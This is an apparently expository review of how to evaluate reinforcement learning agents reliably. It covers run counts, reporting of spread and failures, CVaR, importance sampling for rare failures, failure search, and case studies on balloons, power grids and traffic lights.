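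The procedure measures how well an algorithm does with one setting shared across tasks, rather than with settings tuned for each task. A neural network version of Q-learning looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one shared setting it did worse than random play on CliffWorld and LunarLander. The second result is a useful warning for someone who lacks the resources to tune, but someone who will tune the algorithm for a single task may care more about the first.

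### Stopping when the answer is clear

If a researcher who doesn't know $\sigma$ or $\delta$ adds runs until the difference becomes significant, the repeated tests make a false positive more likely. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the false positive rate to about 14%.

*Group sequential tests* allow repeated checks by using a stricter threshold at each one, so that the total error rate stays within the chosen limit. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, 2023) adapts the idea to comparisons of several reinforcement learning algorithms. It stops as early as it can while controlling the probability of making any false claim across all the comparisons. It should need few runs when the algorithms differ greatly and more when the difference is small, though Mathieu considers fewer than five too few in general.

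### Can researchers afford enough runs?

Many studies still report too little for others to check them. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, and found that 39 do not fully define the task, most often because the states are unclear. Many studies also use few runs, and in 2021 Agarwal and colleagues put the usual number at 3 to 10 per task.

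Computing time is one reason researchers use few runs. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. At that rate, a hundred runs per game would take over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, on one GPU.

Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable benchmarking takes too much computation to be the main form of evidence. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. Then they simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead on every task.

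These numbers apply to finding the better algorithm when performance is similar. A user may then lose little by picking the worse one, and a study designed to detect only differences large enough to matter needs fewer runs.

Faster simulators also reduce the computing time needed. CRAX runs on a GPU and processed between 25 and 180 times as many steps per second as an older safety benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full evaluation in two weeks on one GPU, and estimate that the older software would have needed almost a year. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the problem in general, because researchers also move on to more demanding tasks.

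Researchers can also reduce the number of new runs they need by sharing results. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects tracked runs of existing algorithms so that others don't have to repeat them. If 100 runs of the older algorithm were already available in the worked example, 22 runs of the new one would be enough, instead of 36 of each. The shared runs must use the same task version, training budget and scoring method as the new ones.

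Jordan and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks as a check but relying more on experiments that explain how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included explanatory experiments. In one such experiment of their own, they used a small maze where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction to test whether exploration methods improve an agent's decisions throughout the maze or only along its usual route. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved decisions across more of the maze, which a final score from the normal starting point would not have shown.

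Chance still affects the results of such experiments. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are not necessarily easier to analyse statistically. They ran each method in the maze 100 times, which was practical because the maze was small.

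## How should the spread, the worst runs and rare failures be reported?

Suppose a researcher trains ten agents with one algorithm on a task where scores run from 0 to 1,000. Seven agents score 900 and three score 0. The mean is 630, the sample standard deviation is about 435 and the standard error is about 137. PPO's scores on the pendulum task split similarly.

| Summary | Value | What a reader would miss |
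|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 493 to 767 | No run scored in this range |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 195 to 1,065 | The three failures lie outside it, and its top is an impossible score |
| Median | 900 | Any sign of failure |
| Interquartile mean | 750 | Two of the three failures, which it drops |

(A quarter of ten runs is 2.5. The interquartile mean here drops two runs from each end.)

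With two failed runs instead of three, the interquartile mean would be 900, the same as with no failed runs. Patterson and colleagues consider this mean most useful across many games, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the average. On a single task, the runs it drops may be the most important. In Patterson and colleagues' experiments, some DQN agents in the game Lunar Lander flew off into space, and a few in Cliff World learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode.

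When scores split this cleanly, the most useful summary is the number of failed runs, here 3 of 10. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, for the algorithm's failure probability is 11% to 60%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports its results this way. All 50 training seeds reached a certain phase of the task, which gives an interval of 92.9% to 100% for a new seed's chance of reaching it. The researcher should define "failed" before seeing the scores, because a threshold chosen afterwards can make the count look better or worse.

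### Percentile ranges and tolerance intervals

Many score distributions have a long tail instead of two separate groups, so there is no obvious line between success and failure. For these, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the task's whole score range:

$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%$$

Here $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$-th percentile of the runs' scores, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest scores on the task. In the example, this gives (900 − 0)/1,000 = 90%.

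Dividing by the score range makes tasks comparable, but it requires knowing the lowest and highest possible scores. In the DeepMind Control Suite, these are 0 and 1,000 by design. For the MuJoCo tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in their experiments, so a better algorithm would raise $M$ and make every older figure look smaller. They chose the middle 90% as a compromise, to cover most runs without depending on one extreme run, and concede that the choice has no theoretical basis.

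It takes many runs to estimate a 5th percentile. For large $n$ and a smooth distribution, the standard error of the estimate at quantile $q$ is

$$SE = \frac{1}{f(\xi_q)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

where $f(\xi_q)$ is the density of scores at the true percentile. For bell-shaped scores, the 5th percentile has about 2.1 times the standard error of the mean, so matching the mean's precision takes about 4.5 times as many runs. The estimate is much worse if few runs score near the percentile, as happens when it falls in the gap between two peaks.

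A *tolerance interval* allows for this uncertainty. It is a range that contains at least a stated share $\beta$ of all the agents the algorithm could produce, with a stated confidence. Patterson and colleagues start from the sample percentiles and widen the range by an amount that depends on the number of runs. In the simplest version, the range extends from the worst observed run to the best. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the confidence that this range contains a share $\beta$ of future runs is at least

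$$1 - n\beta^{n-1} + (n-1)\beta^n$$

Covering 90% of future runs with 95% confidence takes 46 runs. The table shows what smaller and larger samples allow.

| Training runs | Chance that at least one is among the worst 5% | Share of future runs between the observed worst and best (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 34% |
| 10 | 40% | 61% |
| 20 | 64% | 78% |
| 50 | 92% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

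With five runs, a "5th percentile" is little more than the lowest score, and 77% of the time none of the five comes from the worst 5% of the distribution. Five runs therefore show very little about the tail, although a percentile range still describes those runs more faithfully than a standard deviation, as Tanaka and Mahmood argue. A percentile range needs at least 50 runs, and preferably 100, to be a useful guide to how future agents will perform.

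Patterson and colleagues show that a small sample of runs can miss rare failures. About 5% of DQN's runs perform very badly on PuddleWorld, a small task, so ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In one sample of ten without any, the average was too high, and four types of interval around it failed to include the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to show the spread, and 30 to estimate the mean accurately.

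The time limit on episodes also affects how bad a failure looks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. When Patterson and colleagues stopped episodes of this task after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the EQRC algorithm appeared much better and much more consistent, because the shorter limit reduced the penalty for getting stuck.

### Plotting whole runs

A learning curve usually shows the mean score at each point in training, with a shaded band around it. If seven runs each jump from 0 to 900 at different times and three stay at 0, the mean climbs gradually to 630, so the curve looks like steady improvement even though no agent improved steadily.

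Tanaka and Mahmood instead rank the runs by their average return over training, draw every run's curve faintly, and highlight the complete curves of the 5th, 50th and 95th percentile runs. In the example, a reader would see three flat lines and seven sudden jumps. This works with any number of runs, although with five it makes more sense to draw all the curves in the same style and leave out the percentile labels.

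Learning curves from individual runs also show instability that averaging removes. In Patterson and colleagues' comparison of 50 DQN runs on Mountain Car, the median run's score fluctuated considerably more than the mean curve.

### The worst agents and the worst episodes

A percentile marks where the bad outcomes begin, but not how bad they get. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. Chan and colleagues define it as

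$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of $X$, for example the 5th percentile if $\alpha$ is 0.05. The outcomes can be the scores of different training runs or the episodes of one trained agent, and the two can give opposite verdicts. Compare two algorithms with the same mean:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
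|---|---|---|
| Agents it produces | 70% always score 900, 30% always score 0 | All score 900 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest |
| Mean return | 630 | 630 |
| Average of the worst 30% of agents | 0 | 630 |
| Average of one agent's worst 30% of episodes | 900 for a successful agent | 0 for every agent |

Someone who can train many agents in a simulator and keep the best should choose A. Five runs have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one agent that always scores 900, and a few test episodes will identify it. Retraining B never produces such an agent. The relevant measure for this user is CVaR over the chosen agent's episodes, since a bad training run only wastes computing time. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) similarly notes that consistent training means fewer runs are needed to find the best agents. But variation between runs can also help this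 user, because when two algorithms have bell-shaped scores with equal means, the more variable one tends to produce the better top agent.

Someone who has to train on the real system, such as a working heating plant, may get only one run. With A, there is a 30% chance that this run produces a useless agent. CVaR over training runs measures this risk. The agent also controls the system while it is still learning, so sudden drops in performance during training matter as well.

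CVaR takes much more compute to estimate over training runs than over test episodes. For the worst 5%, 1,000 test episodes provide 50 episodes to average, while even 100 training runs provide only five runs.

### Measuring reliability during and after training

Chan and colleagues combined these ideas into seven measures. They measure spread with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

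| Where scores vary | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | IQR of the changes between successive tests | CVaR of those changes; CVaR of the drop below the best score so far |
| Between training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR of the final scores |
| Between episodes of a trained agent | IQR across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

The IQR alone can miss failures. If two of the ten runs in the opening example had failed instead of three, the IQR would be zero. CVaR measures the tail, which the IQR excludes.

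Risk over time has two measures because a large loss can build up in small steps. If an agent's successive test scores are 400, 300, 350 and 200, the largest single drop is 150, but the agent ends 200 points below its best. Using changes between tests instead of raw scores prevents steady improvement from counting as instability.

Before comparing runs, Chan and colleagues smooth each learning curve so that brief fluctuations do not look like lasting differences between agents. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, for example, the final scores of DQN agents varied less between seeds when the researchers averaged the last several tests than when they used only the last one.

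Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on MuJoCo tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 test episodes for each trained agent. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, which were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, though, both did relatively poorly on spread and risk across episodes. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly higher median score than IQN, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures.

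These results show that an algorithm can be best on average and still be a poor choice for someone who cares about bad episodes. They do not show how much reliability a user would lose, because Chan and colleagues averaged each algorithm's rank across tasks, and a tiny difference can change a rank as much as a huge one. The Atari comparison also had only five runs per game, so its CVaR across runs depends almost entirely on the worst of the five.

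### When no failure has occurred

CVaR is of little use for failures so rare that the test contains none. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test has not excluded with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 episodes without a failure, the tester can exclude only failure rates above 1%. A single failure in 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. The same reasoning applies to training runs. If ten out of ten succeed, the algorithm could still fail in up to 26% of runs. The 26% comes from the exact formula, which is more accurate than $3/n$ for such small samples.

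The episodes have to be independent and come from the conditions the agent will meet in use. If nothing varies between them, as can happen in a deterministic game, 300 episodes without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 test episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of including no falls. They also imagine a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need about 300 million accident-free miles to show that the car is worth deploying.

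### Testing more often where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of episodes needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a robot meets an icy floor in 1% of episodes. It falls in 10% of those episodes and never on a dry floor, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the tester would expect one fall, but would see none 37% of the time.

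Now let the tester put the robot on ice in half of the episodes. Each episode gets a weight, the natural probability of its starting condition $x$ divided by its probability in the test:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. An icy episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. With about 500 icy episodes and 50 falls, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, which is correct. Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate, compared with 100% for ordinary testing. Getting the same precision from ordinary testing would take about 53,000 episodes.

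The method depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose a loose cable lies on the floor in 0.1% of natural episodes and always trips the robot, which doubles the true failure rate to 0.2%. If the tester considers cables harmless and includes them in only 0.001% of test episodes, 99% of 1,000-episode tests will contain no cable. The estimate from these tests will be about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the remaining 1%, a single cable episode has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimates are right on average over many tests, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong.

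A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\lambda$ of the test episodes from natural conditions, so that no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when estimating very low error rates of language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to certify control systems. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the largest weight is 10 instead of 100, but 1,000 episodes would still have only about a 10% chance of including a cable. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that a badly chosen test distribution can give the estimate infinite variance, and that even finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable answer with a limited number of samples.

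Uneven weights also make a small test less informative. A common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which equals the number of episodes when all weights are the same. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a robot arm that picks up a banana. They estimated that extra training on risky situations, with a switch between the old and new controllers, cut its failure rate from 11.15% to 3.72%. The 50 physical trials had an effective sample size of only 12.44, and He and colleagues call the estimates imprecise. The effective sample size is only a rough warning, because it ignores which trials failed. In the icy-floor example, it would be about 510 for 1,000 weighted episodes, even though they estimate the failure rate far better than 1,000 ordinary episodes would.

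Weighting is often the only practical way to measure very low failure rates in simulation. In a study by He and colleagues, a simulated robot dog initially failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary testing would take about 280,000 attempts to measure that rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

Choosing the starting conditions does not help if a failure comes from the agent's own random choices. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses this by altering a copy of the model to produce the rare behaviour more often, then weighting the results to correct for the change. The paper covers events as rare as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

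### Searching for failures

An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes provides almost no examples from which to learn what is dangerous. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using its earlier, weaker versions, which failed more often:

1. During training, they recorded each episode's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting condition $x$.
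3. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.
4. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with $q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, which minimises the variance if $f$ is accurate. A condition 100 times as risky as another gets ten times as much extra testing.

They evaluated five agents on each of two tasks. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

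| Task | One failure: random testing | One failure: guided search | Failure rate: random testing | Failure rate: guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided search found failures 198 times faster than random testing in driving and 3,100 times faster with the humanoid. The speedup for estimating the failure rate was much smaller, about 14 times in driving and 34 times with the humanoid, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure rather than find just one. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of 50 humanoid agents had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. Guided sampling picked an agent over three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

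This approach relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training created a new weakness, the network would not have been trained on examples of it and might rate the dangerous conditions as safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result whenever they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help with new failures too rare for random testing to find.

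Failure records from training can also be out of date. Xu, Wang and colleagues (*DreamTest*, 2026) retested a parking agent on the situations in its training log, and more than half of the recorded failures no longer occurred. Some search methods start from recorded failures, and earlier evaluations counted rediscovered failures as successes. Xu and colleagues count only new failures.

Their own method trains a world model on the log and uses it to predict how each test episode would unfold. It then runs the most promising candidates in the real simulator. In 50 simulator runs, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with a humanoid and 12.2 in a driving task. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. These agents failed in roughly 1% to 13% of ordinary episodes, so the results don't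 show how well the method works on one-in-100,000 failures.

A high failure count from a search doesn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use. The humanoid failed in 43% of the selected episodes but in only 6.6% of ordinary ones. Many of the failures may also come from the same weakness, since a tiny change to a starting position can produce the same fall again. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the agent behaved, and their method covered more groups than the other methods at almost every level of detail.

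According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), good agents earn high rewards almost everywhere, so a search for low rewards has little to guide it. The paper's method instead prioritises situations that should be difficult given the task, and it cut testing costs by over 50% compared with random testing.

### A reporting list

- Give the score of every training run, and plot individual learning curves.
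- State how many runs failed, out of how many, with an interval and a definition of failure fixed in advance.
- Label every ± as either the spread between runs or the uncertainty of the mean.
- With about 50 runs or more, add a percentile range or tolerance interval. With fewer, give the worst and best runs.
- For CVaR, give the fraction, the number of outcomes it averages, and whether they are training runs or episodes of one agent.
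- If the agent will learn on a real system, report its largest drops during training.
- Give the time limit on episodes and the highest and lowest scores used for rescaling.
- If no failures occurred, give the number of independent episodes and the upper bound of about $3/n$.
- For importance sampling, describe the test distribution and give the largest weight and the effective sample size.
- For a failure search, report the number of distinct new failures, and estimate the failure rate separately.

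## Which test environments come closer to real-world risk?

Suppose a balloon drifts for two days, and the wind along one direction differs from the forecast by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. In three minutes, an error of that size moves the balloon 360 metres from its planned position. If every three-minute step brings a fresh, independent error, most of the errors cancel, and after 960 steps the balloon is typically 11 kilometres off. If each error lasts six hours, it is typically 122 kilometres off, and if a single error lasts the full two days, 346. When each error lasts $L$ of the $N$ steps, the final displacement has a standard deviation of

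$$\sigma\,\Delta t\,\sqrt{NL}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the wind error and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. A controller that has to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station can ignore independent errors. It has to notice the lasting ones and correct for them, even though the error at any one moment is no larger.

Persistence is one of five features that make randomness matter for risk. The randomness should also force the agent to react, so that a plan fixed in advance does worse. It should include rare events that do far more harm than ordinary ones, and it should change over the years, as weather and demand do. Part of its cause should be hidden, so the agent has to infer it from what it observes. The noise that researchers add to games has few of these features. Sticky actions, for example, delay each move independently of earlier delays and usually do little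 harm.

### Balloons in the wind

Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines, so they could only move up or down to find a wind blowing the right way, and they could measure the wind only where they were. According to the developers of *RLHAB*, an open balloon simulator from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, the task would be straightforward deterministic planning if forecasts were perfect. Real forecasts, however, occasionally have the wind direction wrong by up to 180 degrees.

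Loon is a rare case in which engineers tested a simulated result on the real system. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google trained a controller on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In simulation, the trained controller clearly beat StationSeeker, Loon's hand-designed controller. In July 2019, it also did better than a nearby StationSeeker balloon in a first flight over Peru. A later version, Perciatelli44, then steered a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. Although StationSeeker was known to perform very well at that location, Perciatelli44 kept the balloons in range more often and used less power.

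Those 3,000 hours equal about 62 two-day trials, but fewer independent ones, because balloons near the same place in the same weeks share much of their weather. A safety layer also surrounded the trained network, so the flights tested the two together. AI Business reports that the learned controller spent an average of 55.1% of its time within 50 kilometres of the target, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of 3.5 hours per day. Candido gives no figure for how far performance in flight fell short of simulation.

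Greaves and Castro (2022) announced an open simulator of the same task in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. A neural network trained on historical data generates the wind forecasts, and a noise model adds forecast errors. The balloon depends on its battery at night, so if the controller uses too much power in the evening, the balloon can barely manoeuvre before dawn. A bad decision can therefore reduce performance many hours later.

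Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, used this simulator to compare Perciatelli44 with a planner that needs no training. The planner works as follows:

1. It estimates the current forecast error at each altitude from the errors the balloon has measured along its route.
2. It proposes about 100 plans for the next 12 hours, most of which move to a randomly chosen altitude, and simulates each one.
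3. It takes the best plan and improves it step by step, using the equations of the balloon's motion to calculate which changes would keep it closer to the station.
4. It follows the plan for 72 minutes and then starts again.

Both controllers flew the same 10,000 simulated two-day trials.

| Average per trial | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Low-battery safety violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
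| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.001 s |

Exact physics does not explain the planner's win. The planner had the unusual advantage of calculating with the simulator's own physics, but it still beat Perciatelli44 when Pasetsky and colleagues gave it a much cruder model of the balloon. Both controllers also received the same wind information. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Perciatelli44 had trained for more than a month in Loon's production simulator. It may have been at a disadvantage because it had not trained from scratch in the simulator used for the test. Pasetsky and colleagues could not determine whether its network was too limited or had trained too little.

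The ranking also depended on the size of the forecast errors. The planner's lead shrank as the researchers multiplied the errors, and it disappeared at about three times the normal level. The planner treats its wind estimate as certain, so it commits to a detailed plan even when the estimate is poor. Perciatelli44 caps extreme wind readings before they reach its network, which may protect it. An operator choosing between the two controllers would therefore need to know how large real forecast errors are, and the simulator's default noise may not match them.

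### Winds measured by weather balloons

Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that simply adding noise to a forecast is unrealistic. Real winds can blow in the opposite direction to the forecast, and errors at different altitudes are often unrelated. The researchers built a second wind field from weather-balloon measurements over the southwestern United States. In their simulation, the agent receives the standard wind data as its forecast, but the measured winds move the balloon.

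The gap between the two wind fields varied a lot across the days compared. At one pressure level, the wind directions differed by 62 degrees on average on 17 January 2023 and by 14 degrees on 17 July. A benchmark with a single noise level would represent at most one of those days.

Schuler and colleagues tested one trained DQN agent on 5,000 simulated 20-hour flights in each of four months. Station-keeping depends on finding winds in opposite directions at different altitudes, so they also counted how many forecasts lacked such winds.

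| Month (2023) | Forecasts with no opposing winds | Agent's time within 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| January | 34% | 20% |
| April | 23% | 39% |
| July | 9% | 51% |
| October | 73% | 31% |

Testing only in July would have made the agent look two and a half times as good as testing only in January. The October figure probably overstates the agent's performance, because the test flights appear to exclude forecasts without opposing winds. Agents trained in one region also did much worse in another.

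Even this simulator alters its wind data. Weather balloons go up only every 12 hours, and Schuler and colleagues compressed each interval into three hours to make the winds more variable. They reasoned that an agent that copes with abrupt changes should also cope with gradual ones. They had not yet flown the trained agents on real balloons, so the effect of this choice on real flights is unknown.

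### Power grids with faults

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. An agent has to keep a grid running for a simulated month in five-minute steps, while demand and renewable generation vary. A blackout ends the attempt, whereas a balloon that drifts out of range can come back. The agent can reroute power by switching connections, which is almost free, or change the output of generators, which is expensive.

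In some versions, a random line fails without warning and stays out of service for several steps. Power then flows through other lines, and the simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. An unlucky fault can therefore spread if the response is slow. The episode ends if supply no longer meets demand or part of the grid becomes isolated.

The table shows the average share of the month that PPO agents survived when they could switch connections, with five training runs per entry. The *idle rule* makes the agent do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The *recovery rule* uses those quiet periods to restore the grid's original layout.

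| Grid | Random line failures | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Agents kept only the small grid running for most of the month. On the 36-substation grid, the best PPO version lasted about nine days. Random failures probably don't explain most of the drop, because agents also failed early on the 118-substation grid when it had no random failures. With either simple rule, agents survived longer on the version with random failures, perhaps because it also had batteries. The rules made a large difference in every case, so comparing learning algorithms without them would miss much of what determines performance.

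*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of failures better by training PPO on the same 14-substation grid with and without them. It also records how often the grid is overloaded and how many different lines are affected. These measures of near misses help distinguish agents that survive equally long.

Real operators require the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1 security, which is stricter than testing random failures. The 36-substation grid has 59 lines, so checking them all takes 59 tests for a given operating state. If a simulator instead picks lines at random with equal probability, every line will have failed at least once only after about 275 failures on average. Marchesini and colleagues therefore recommend checking every component or searching for the failures that do the most damage.

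Grid operators helped develop the power-grid benchmark, but its demand and generation data are synthetic. Real grids can have thousands of connection points, and their operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating instead of waiting for one to disconnect. The researchers call the benchmark a first step and do not present it as a test of readiness for deployment.

### Safety as a cost limit

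An agent can earn a high reward for keeping a power grid running even if the grid's lines were often overloaded. Safety benchmarks therefore measure harm separately as a *cost*, and the agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost below a limit. In the CRAX benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, for example, a robot has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas, or walk forward without exceeding a speed limit. CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty.

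No algorithm was best throughout, and a table of rewards alone would not have shown how much they differed in safety. Among the methods designed for safety, P3O, which increases the penalty when an agent exceeds the cost limit, had the highest reward most often, in 8 of the 24 comparisons. But it stayed within the limit in only 71% of them. PPOLag, which adjusts the weight of the cost during training, stayed within the limit in 96% but had the highest reward in only two. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the limit in 12%.

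The limit requires the average cost per episode to stay below 25. Suppose a robot causes no harm in 96% of episodes and a cost of 600 in the other 4%. Its average cost is 24, so it counts as safe. A second robot that brushes against a hazard in every episode, for a cost of 26 each time, counts as unsafe. Someone worried about accidents would probably prefer the second robot. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this kind of limit. CVaR of the cost would reveal the first robot's accidents.

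Most of the randomness described for CRAX is in where goals and hazards appear, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can avoid visible dangers in a new layout. It is a weaker test of whether an agent can recover from a sudden fault or prepare for a danger it can't yet see.

### Adding real-world difficulties one at a time

The Real-World Reinforcement Learning Suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, adds difficulties to standard simulated robots. Its developers list nine challenges that separate laboratory tasks from practical ones:

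- learning on the live system from little data
- delays in sensors, actions or rewards
- large numbers of measurements and possible actions
- safety limits
- systems that are partly hidden or change over time
- several goals, or badly specified ones
- decisions in real time
- learning from old records without new trials
- explaining decisions to operators

The suite can simulate several of these difficulties directly. For instance, a sensor can stick at one value for several steps, or a robot's physical properties can drift from one episode to the next. An engineer can use the suite to find out which difficulty breaks a controller, but not how often that difficulty will occur, because the experimenter chooses the size and frequency of each disturbance. If those settings were based on measurements from a particular machine, the results would come much closer to a risk estimate.

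*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) adds real photographs and videos to simple tasks. In one set of tasks, the agent moves a small window over a photograph to identify what it shows or find an object in it. In another, videos of cars driving replace the black background of Atari games. Real images contain structure that random pixels lack, and a photograph collection can be split into training and test sets.

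The videos change realistically from frame to frame but don't affect the game, so a memorised list of actions would score the same with or without them. These benchmarks therefore test whether an agent can pick out what matters in a cluttered scene, but not whether it can handle random consequences. The Atari version also used the same 840 videos in training and testing, so it doesn't test how agents handle unfamiliar backgrounds. The researchers tried videos in MuJoCo tasks too, but left those tasks out of the benchmark after finding that the learned policies didn't use their observations at all.

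### The choice of task can decide the verdict

Even a realistic task can mislead if it is only one example of the problem. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, demonstrated this with traffic lights. Earlier work often compared controllers at a few selected intersections. The researchers collected 164 different ones from Salt Lake City and calculated each method's overall score as

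$$\sum_i s_i\, p_i$$

where $s_i$ is the average delay per vehicle at intersection $i$, relative to a simple untuned timer, and $p_i$ is the weight given to that intersection according to how common it is. A score below 1 means less delay than the timer.

IPPO, a version of PPO, scored 0.84 at a single intersection in Ingolstadt but 1.7 over the Salt Lake City intersections, the worst of the six methods. The two methods that used no reinforcement learning, a tuned timer and Max pressure, beat all four that did. Max pressure gives green to the directions where the queue is longest compared with the queue ahead.

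The learning methods trained separately on each intersection, so unfamiliar layouts did not cause their failures. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that designers may fit the reward and other choices to the example they use. In a simulated pendulum task, for instance, a force penalty that suits a light pendulum may discourage the agent from swinging up a heavy one. The researchers also found conflicting rankings of algorithms in simple control tasks. PPO and TRPO flew a simulated quadcopter equally well through one obstacle course, but PPO did much better on another.

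More training runs in Ingolstadt would only have made the estimate for Ingolstadt more precise. A city that wants one method for all its traffic lights needs to test methods on a sample of its own intersections, chosen before anyone sees the results.

Algorithms can rank differently on two benchmarks that share a name. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared algorithms on two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 30 seeds each. In the version from OpenAI Gym, the usual source of the MuJoCo tasks, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC. In the DeepMind Control Suite version, both earned no reward, while SAC made some progress.

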